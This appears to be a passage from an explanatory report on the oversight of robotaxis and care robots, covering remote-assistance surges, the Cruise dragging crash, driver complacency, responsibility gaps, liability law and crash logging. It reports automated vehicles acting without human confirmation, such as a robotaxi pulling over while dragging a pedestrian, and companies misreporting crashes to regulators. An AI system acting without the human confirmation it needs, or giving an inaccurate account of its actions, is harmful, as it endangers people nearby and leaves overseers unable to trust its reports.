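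The cars had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself.

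KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Both seem to mistake stops for cars, because only 829 Waymos drove in the area during those hours, averaging about two long stops each. Ordinary congestion also caused some of those stops. The number of cars that got stuck waiting for a helper is therefore lower than the headlines suggested, but Waymo hasn't published it.

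Even so, SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Staff or tow trucks had to retrieve about 60 cars, and first responders moved two themselves. A 2024 state law gave operators until July 2026 to staff a hotline where first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

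A queue like this can build up suddenly. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at a time; the other figures here are invented. If each request takes 30 seconds, the agents can answer 140 a minute. Nobody waits long at 100 requests a minute, but at 170 the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than two minutes to answer. By the comparison above, asking would then be the worse choice, even though each car was following a rule that made sense on an ordinary day.

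A company that tests one car at an unlit traffic light can miss a failure that appears only when hundreds of cars are uncertain what to do at the same time. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, notes that some robotaxis were also blocking one another. A helper who deals with each car separately might not know which one to move first.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask for help less often. Both measures should help in another power cut, but they may not help with other surprises. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only car park for the city's fireworks and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). A more general solution is to limit the fleet to what remote staff can handle. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and offers fewer robotaxis when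 necessary.

Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance. A good first rule would require companies to test it under a sudden surge in requests.

### How many helpers there are, and how quickly they answer

In February, Waymo (2026) reported 70 agents for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. It has since added cars but has not given an updated ratio.

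All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and added that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Its published figures still allow a rough upper limit. Seventy agents working around the clock for a week provide about 42 million seconds, or 10.6 seconds for each of the 4 million miles the cars drive that week. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the agents can answer at most one request every 2.8 miles on average.

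The real rate is presumably much lower, since agents are not always busy, but the limit is too high to show that Waymo's cars need little help. Cruise told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars used remote assistance every four to five miles on average and that it had about one agent for every 15 to 20 cars.

Markey's office also collected figures on one-way message delays between vehicle and helper. The typical delay is 100 to 140 milliseconds at May Mobility and 200 at Nuro. At Waymo, it is 150 milliseconds when the helper is in the United States and 250 when the helper is abroad. At Motional, messages take 300 milliseconds to reach the helper and 80 to come back.

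These delays matter most when a person drives the car remotely. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers 5.4 metres at 40 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort, but only at speeds up to 10 mph. When a helper needs several seconds to answer a question, the transmission delay makes little difference, and the danger is that the scene changes while the helper is thinking.

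Companies prepare for a lost connection by having the vehicle stop without help. Aurora, for example, designs its driverless trucks to pull off the freeway if nobody answers. Markey's staff note that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place unaided. That assumption is reasonable if the truck has lost only its phone signal, but weaker if it requested help because it couldn't determine where the road goes.

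Remote staff also have limits. Aurora's work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours a day at the screen. Waymo judges its agents on accuracy and speed, and if they make a mistake, it immediately withdraws their certification until they retrain. Speed is a sensible goal at a dark junction, but it could encourage agents to answer "no" too quickly when asked about a school bus.

### The Cruise collision

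On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Then it pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

Cruise's software had a subsystem that decided what the car should do after a crash. According to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, the car would pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. This time the software misclassified the crash as a side impact, according to Fortune (2024). Pulling over would have been right if the car had only been scraped along the door.

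Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the robotaxi's software stopped tracking the woman after the first car hit her. When the robotaxi began to pull over, the software no longer took into account that the vehicle had just run over someone. One of its cameras captured part of her legs, but the software didn't recognise them. The software had misinterpreted the situation but registered no uncertainty, so nothing prompted it to ask for help.

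A car can't be relied on to ask for help with a danger it hasn't detected. Koopman suggests avoiding this problem by having the car wait for a person's confirmation before moving after any crash with a pedestrian. The car would still have to detect that it had hit someone, but it wouldn't have to detect where the pedestrian was. The drawback is that the car would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily for a minute or two.

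The Waymo that hit a girl in Santa Monica in January 2026 similarly came to rest in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Yet Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" confirmation from a person. If they do so even when someone may be under the car, that is hard to reconcile with the lesson of the Cruise crash.

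According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but that information didn't reach the company's crisis team, which worked it out only early the next morning. As a result, nobody could use what the contractors knew to decide whether the other cars should stay on the road that night.

Cruise then withheld part of what it knew, at first telling some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. In meetings, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the car dragging her, but they didn't mention the dragging, even though connection problems kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell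 woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

There are reasons to treat that conclusion cautiously. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report, though otherwise strikingly detailed about Cruise, covers almost none of the two companies' dealings with each other. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Regulators who believed the first account would have thought that the car had made a proper safe stop, when its attempt to do so caused the dragging.

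### Why supervision weakens as the machine improves

A remote helper waits to be asked a question, but the driver of a Level 2 car has to notice problems unprompted, which becomes harder as the car gets better at driving.

Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its driver, who has learned not to trust it, catches 99.9% of them. That leaves one uncaught mistake every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the system so that it makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles. The driver now goes most of a year without seeing one and starts reading messages. If the driver catches only 90% of the mistakes, there is still one uncaught mistake every 100,000 miles, so the improvement has not made anyone safer.

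These numbers are invented, but drivers do become less attentive. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Ian Reagan of IIHS and colleagues gave volunteers cars with different kinds of driver assistance for a month. Those whose cars helped with steering were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning. The trial had only 20 drivers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. IIHS researchers later monitored 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles.

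Even trained, paid drivers can stop watching the road when a car drives itself. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road, one of the crashes in NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. The car had a safety driver whose whole job was to watch, but NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency.

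A more recent death shows how hard it can be to tell whether supervision failed. At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The 26-year-old driver said that "Full Self-Driving" was on. According to the highway patrol, video showed the car braking and steering left before its right front hit the man (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). At least one other vehicle then struck him.

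The available accounts don't show whether the driver or the software braked, or whether the driver was paying attention. Even an alert driver might have hit him. On the assumptions used earlier, a car at 70 mph needs about 117 metres to stop, and dipped headlights often light less road than that. So the crash is weak evidence about attention, though it raises the question of whether the car should have been going slower in the dark. Better evidence that the system needs watching comes from an investigation NHTSA opened in October 2025, which covers 58 reports of the system ignoring traffic lights, veering into oncoming traffic or using the wrong lane.

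Crash statistics can also hide failures of supervision. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has questioned Tesla's practice of counting a crash against the system only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If the software steers a car into danger and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, Tesla would not count that crash against the system.

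### Help for care robots

Care homes currently supervise robots by keeping a person beside them. Staff sat through every session with Navel, the talking robot in the German pilot, and most residents needed their support to interact with it, according to the International Federation of Robotics. This requires one helper for every robot in use, compared with one for every 43 Waymos. But the helper can see the whole room and intervene immediately, and residents in the pilot were free to leave at any time.

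A lapse in the helper's attention rarely matters during a conversation, but it could when a robot is lifting someone, and the problem of Level 2 cars would reappear. In the care home with 240 transfers a day, a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about once every four days. If ten carers share the watching, each sees a failure about once every six weeks. By then many will be doing other jobs during the lift, such as folding towels. The home could keep them involved by giving them part of the task, such as steadying the resident's legs, but the robot would then save less time.

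Remote operation, which 1X planned for its humanoid NEO, would let one person help robots in many homes. Delay matters much more when a robot is touching someone than when a taxi is stationary. If a home robot had the same delays as Waymo's connection to the Philippines, the operator would see a slip 250 milliseconds late, and a command would take another 250 to arrive. Even if the operator reacted instantly, something in free fall would drop 1.2 metres in that half second, more than the height of most beds. So a remote operator could tell a robot which cupboard holds the cups, but the robot would have to prevent a fall by itself.

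A home robot has no neutral place to pull over to. If its connection fails while it is fetching a cup, it can put the cup down and stay out of the doorway. But before it starts supporting someone on the stairs, it must be able to finish without help. Even switching off may be dangerous for a humanoid, because it needs power to stay upright.

A power cut could cause the same rush of requests in a care home as it did in San Francisco. At night, two carers might look after forty residents. If the power fails and six robots request help at once, the carers have to know which one is holding somebody. The home could avoid this by letting robots lift only as many residents at once as there are carers free to take over, much as Zoox limits its robotaxis.

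Asking for help also reduces privacy, especially when a care robot does it. A stranger helping a taxi sees a public street, but a care robot is most likely to be unsure when someone is half dressed, distressed or on the bathroom floor, and a remote helper can't advise it without seeing or hearing the situation. Software could blur the person's body and face, but that might hide a grimace the helper needs to see. The resident could insist that helpers ask before looking, but after a fall she may be unable to answer.

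## Who answers when the machine causes harm

A taxi driver who carelessly runs someone over can explain what happened, apologise to the family, go to prison and lose her licence. A driverless taxi can at best supply data for an explanation, so a company or a person has to explain, apologise and take the punishment, or no one will.

Of the penalties human drivers face, losing the licence is the easiest to apply to machines. An order like the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ban on Waymo's taxis using freeways works better on machines than on people, because it covers every car that runs the same software. Such an order can also affect operations outside the state. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had been doing so, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

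Punishment is harder to transfer to a company. A court can fine a company but can't imprison it, and the fine falls partly on shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong. Victims can get an explanation if the machine kept a record and the company shares it. The company can also sincerely apologise for releasing bad software, since that was its own act. But if a robot drops a man's mother, he may want an apology from the person who dropped her, and no such person exists.

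### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person seems fairly to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), about machines that learn. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a similar case about autonomous weapons, arguing that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer and pointless to blame the weapon. Put together, and applied to vehicles and care robots, the argument runs:

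1. We can fairly blame a person for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. When a machine has learned its behaviour, sometimes nobody who made or used it could have foreseen or prevented what it did.
3. We cannot fairly blame the machine, because it cannot understand blame or suffer punishment.
4. Some of the harms it causes are of a kind for which somebody ought to be to blame.
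5. So for some harms somebody ought to be to blame, but nobody fairly can be.

The argument depends largely on how precisely a person has to foresee a harm. Waymo's engineers presumably did not foresee that new predictions about other road users would send taxis past stopped school buses. But any engineer knows that changing one part of a program can upset another, and it is fair to expect a company to check for such problems when it installs the change in thousands of cars. Much of what looks like a gap in responsibility is therefore ordinary carelessness at the company months earlier.

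Careful people also cause harm without being to blame, for example when a child runs out in front of a slow, attentive driver. Nobody calls that a responsibility gap. The argument for a gap depends on cases in which a machine does something a person would be blamed for. A carer who kept lifting a woman while she screamed would be to blame. If a robot did the same, and its maker had tested it thoroughly and the care home had followed the manual, perhaps nobody would be. Such cases are possible but probably much rarer than cases in which somebody failed to take proper care.

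Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as asking for reasons, expressing disapproval and imposing sanctions, and that we can adapt these to machines and the people around them. This describes well how people can still respond after an accident, for example by questioning the maker and correcting the robot. But correcting a robot isn't the same as blaming it, so a family looking for someone who deserves blame may still find no one.

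Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), think people use the label "responsibility gap" for several problems without distinguishing them. In the hypothetical examples here, a robot has dropped a care home resident.

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody deserves blame or punishment for the fall |
| Moral accountability | Nobody can tell her son why the robot let go |
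| Public accountability | Inspectors cannot find out how a publicly run home came to rely on it |
| Active responsibility | Before the fall, nobody thought that preventing it was their job |

This is the most useful of the replies, because a care home can deal with most of these problems without settling who deserves blame. A good log would help with the explanations, and a clear rota would show whose job it was to prevent the fall. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to ensure that a system responds to the right human reasons, and that at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

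John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. Some choices leave a person feeling guilty whatever they do. A carer alone at night may hear two residents call at once and know that one will have to wait in pain. Letting a machine decide whom to help first would spare her that guilt. Danaher accepts that this has drawbacks. One is that the home's manager, who chose to have only one carer on duty, might escape blame along with her. The gap seems welcome only if it relieves the carer and leaves the manager answerable.

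### Naming the responsible company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to prevent a gap in responsibility by settling who answers for a car's driving before it goes on the road. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. Anyone at the controls while the system drives is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, including if it speeds or jumps a red light. They still have to insure the car and wear a seat belt, and they lose the immunity if they don't take over in time when the car signals them to. For a taxi with nobody at the controls, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

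Compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 law. The insurer pays anyone injured by an insured car that was driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, which would be very expensive. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, as Cruise did in the United States. Managers can be prosecuted too, so people who hide a danger can still go to prison. The government aims to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

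California's approach is more piecemeal. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) tells officers to leave the notice with the car's registration papers or hand it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving might injure someone. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit.

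A person who gets a ticket pays a fine and may eventually lose their licence, but the notice itself carries no set penalty, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the state relies on companies to report themselves.

A small fine for each offence would have little effect on a company of Waymo's size, so the lack of one may matter less than what the DMV does with the notices. Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had done so to just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. It can now also reduce the number of cars, limit their areas, roads or hours, or require a person on board. These measures are easier to use because they don't shut down a whole service over one fault.

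### Certification, recalls and the Cybercab

American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but don't test how well software drives. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), there are about 1,000 of the vehicles, and the agency is examining how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some of the standards didn't apply to them.

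One of those standards requires a foot control for the brakes, which makes little sense in a car that nobody drives. NHTSA is rewriting several such rules but insists that the existing ones apply until it finishes. Zoox, whose robotaxis also lack ordinary controls, petitioned the agency and got approval in July, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

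The agency sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla's public reply is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential business information. The agency can still read the answers and act on them, so Tesla remains answerable to it, but passengers in Austin cannot find out why Tesla considers the car legal.

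A recall also holds the maker accountable to a limited extent, because the company has to describe the defect and repair every affected car. Software repairs may take only days. A recall doesn't compensate anyone or assign blame, and it doesn't always end the problem. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways once in 2026, before the DMV's ban.

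### The Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

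Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, since the law and the owner's manual required him to stay in control. The victims' lawyers replied that the company had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and allowed it to operate on a road it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence had each caused the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

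The jury set total compensation at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to nearly $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the cap is based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh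 Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and points out that the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

A driver's larger share of the fault doesn't excuse the company, though the Foundation has a point about the amount. McGee made one mistake, whereas a company that encourages drivers to trust a system too much affects everyone who buys the car. Whatever happens to the $200 million, the verdict shows that a jury can reject the argument that a driver who must supervise the system is solely responsible.

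### Whom people blame

The jury's split resembles findings from psychology experiments. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of the car. In some versions the person drove and the machine could step in, and in others the roles were reversed. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers conclude that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

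*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), by Niek Beckers and colleagues, found that participants mainly blamed the driver for a crash, even though they recognised that automation had made drivers less able to prevent it. People seem to think that a driver who was supposed to be watching should have watched, even when hardly anyone could have.

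People don't always favour the machine, though. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado compared self-driving cars with human drivers who made the same mistakes. Participants blamed the automated cars more, even in situations that were hard for anyone. *Attributing Blame to Robots* (2021), by Caleb Furlough and colleagues, found that people blamed robots more when they were described as autonomous. A person nearby therefore seems to draw blame away from the machine mainly when they are supposed to be in charge.

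These were short fictional stories, whereas the Miami jurors heard evidence for three weeks. But a real case followed the same pattern. After the Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

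A carer who supervises a lifting robot is likely to be in the same position, because she is present and identifiable, and her manager can discipline her by the end of the shift.

### EU rules for care robots

Care robots have no equivalent of Britain's authorised self-driving entity. In the European Union, several general laws divide responsibility for harm, and some are changing as the first capable robots arrive.

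| Law | What it does for care robots | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (2023) | Sets safety requirements that makers must meet before sale | From 20 January 2027; a 2006 directive applies until then |
| Product Liability Directive (2024) | Makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, now including software | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
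| AI Act (2024), banned practices | Forbids AI that exploits age or disability to distort behaviour harmfully | Since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, transparency | Requires talking robots to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products | Requires risk management, logs and human oversight | From 2 August 2028, postponed from 2027 |

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body, rather than the manufacturer, to assess certain safety functions that rely on machine learning. The 2026 changes that postponed the AI Act also appear to regulate AI in machinery mainly through the machinery rules. The Act may therefore apply more directly to a lifting robot sold as a medical device, as patient hoists usually are, than to one sold as machinery.

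Product liability is strict, which means an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Under the new directive, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. Care homes will keep robots bought before the change for years, and residents hurt by those robots will have to rely on the older, less helpful rules.

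The maker's liability doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. The care home has to choose suitable residents, maintain the robot and provide enough trained staff. The supervising carer has to use the robot as she was trained to and step in when she reasonably can. National law governs claims that the home or the carer was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

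### A resident is dropped

Suppose a robot bought in 2027 is moving an 86-year-old woman from her bed to a wheelchair when her leg jerks. The robot's grip slips, and she falls and breaks her hip. The carer assigned to watch is two metres away, folding towels. Who is held responsible depends on what investigators find.

| Finding | Who probably answers |
|---|---|
| A software update had slowed the grip sensor | The maker, even if it tested the update carefully |
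| The home had skipped two services | The care home |
| The home had one carer watching three robots | The care home |
| The robot gave a warning and the carer pressed "continue" | The carer made the mistake, but her employer normally pays |
| Everything worked as designed, but the jerk was stronger than any in testing | Perhaps the maker, perhaps nobody |

In the last case, liability depends on whether the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect. Leg spasms are common among people who need lifting, so a court might well find a robot defective if it cannot cope with one. Someone would then have to pay even though nobody deserves blame. If the court decides otherwise, the woman may get nothing from the maker or the home. A country could still compensate her through a public no-fault scheme, as New Zealand does for accidental injuries.

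More than one party may be responsible for the same harm. Suppose the damages are €90,000 and a court holds the maker one third responsible and the home two thirds, much like the split in Florida. If the maker had to pay only its own share, as Tesla did, the woman would get €30,000 from the maker and have to pursue the home for the rest. Under the EU directive, she can claim the full €90,000 from the maker, which can then try to recover €60,000 from the home. This protects her if the home has no money, and gives makers a reason to care about how homes use their robots.

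The carer is the hardest to judge fairly. She was supposed to be watching, but attention lapses when failures are rare. If the home knew that and gave her the towels anyway, disciplining her would punish the person with the least power over the arrangement. If she was told to keep a hand on the woman's legs and walked away, she is partly to blame.

The woman and her son are owed more than money. The home's manager can apologise, because the home decided to use the robot. The maker can explain the slip, if it knows the cause. A regulator can order every robot with the same fault out of service, which protects other residents better than dismissing one carer would.

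### What the machine has to record

None of these findings is possible without a record. Investigators of the fall would need to know who started the transfer, which software version the robot was running, what forces its sensors measured, when it detected the jerk, what it did next, and what warnings it gave. For a driverless taxi, the record should include what the car detected, which path it chose, and any messages between the car and a remote helper.

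The outcome of the Florida case depended partly on such a record. Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of data from its cameras and computer. Tesla told the victims' lawyers for years that it didn't have this data. In 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's computer from the police and hired a hacker, who found the package and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Thadani and Siddiqui describe how he did it in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

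In its *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida found that Tesla had been negligent but had not deliberately hidden the data, and ordered the company to pay the costs of recovering it. The victims got their evidence partly because the police had kept the computer for five years and a hacker could read it. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, so he could not extract the data after a similar crash today.

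The recovered data allowed both sides to argue from facts. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, which at 62 mph is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer said this proved that an attentive driver could have reacted, while the victims' lawyer said it proved that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. By a rough calculation, firm braking from 170 feet, at 7 metres per second squared, would have slowed the car from 62 mph to about 15 mph before it hit the SUV, a far less dangerous speed.

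Regulators increasingly require such records. The new UN rules require manufacturers to fit a data storage system for automated driving, according to UN News. California's DMV can ask for video and for the car's speed, braking and steering commands after a notice of noncompliance. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires certain robots to log changes to safety software for five years and to keep data on their safety decisions for one year. But late records are of little use to regulators. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had come several months or more after the crashes.

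A log can show what a robot did without explaining why. It may show that the robot registered a push of 20 newtons and continued lifting, but someone still has to work out that its software had classified the push as an obstacle when the person meant it as a refusal. If the robot learned its behaviour, engineers may have to replay the recorded data with small changes, such as a harder push or a raised voice, to find out what would have made it stop. A language model's own account of why it acted is at best a lead to check against the log.

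Care robots also record people in bed and in the bathroom. One compromise is to keep only the last few minutes of recording and save a copy when the robot detects a fall. But the robot that kept offering stew to a man who had turned his head away would have detected nothing unusual and saved nothing. Residents, relatives and staff therefore need a way to save the recording themselves, and an outsider needs the right to see it if the resident or a court gives permission.
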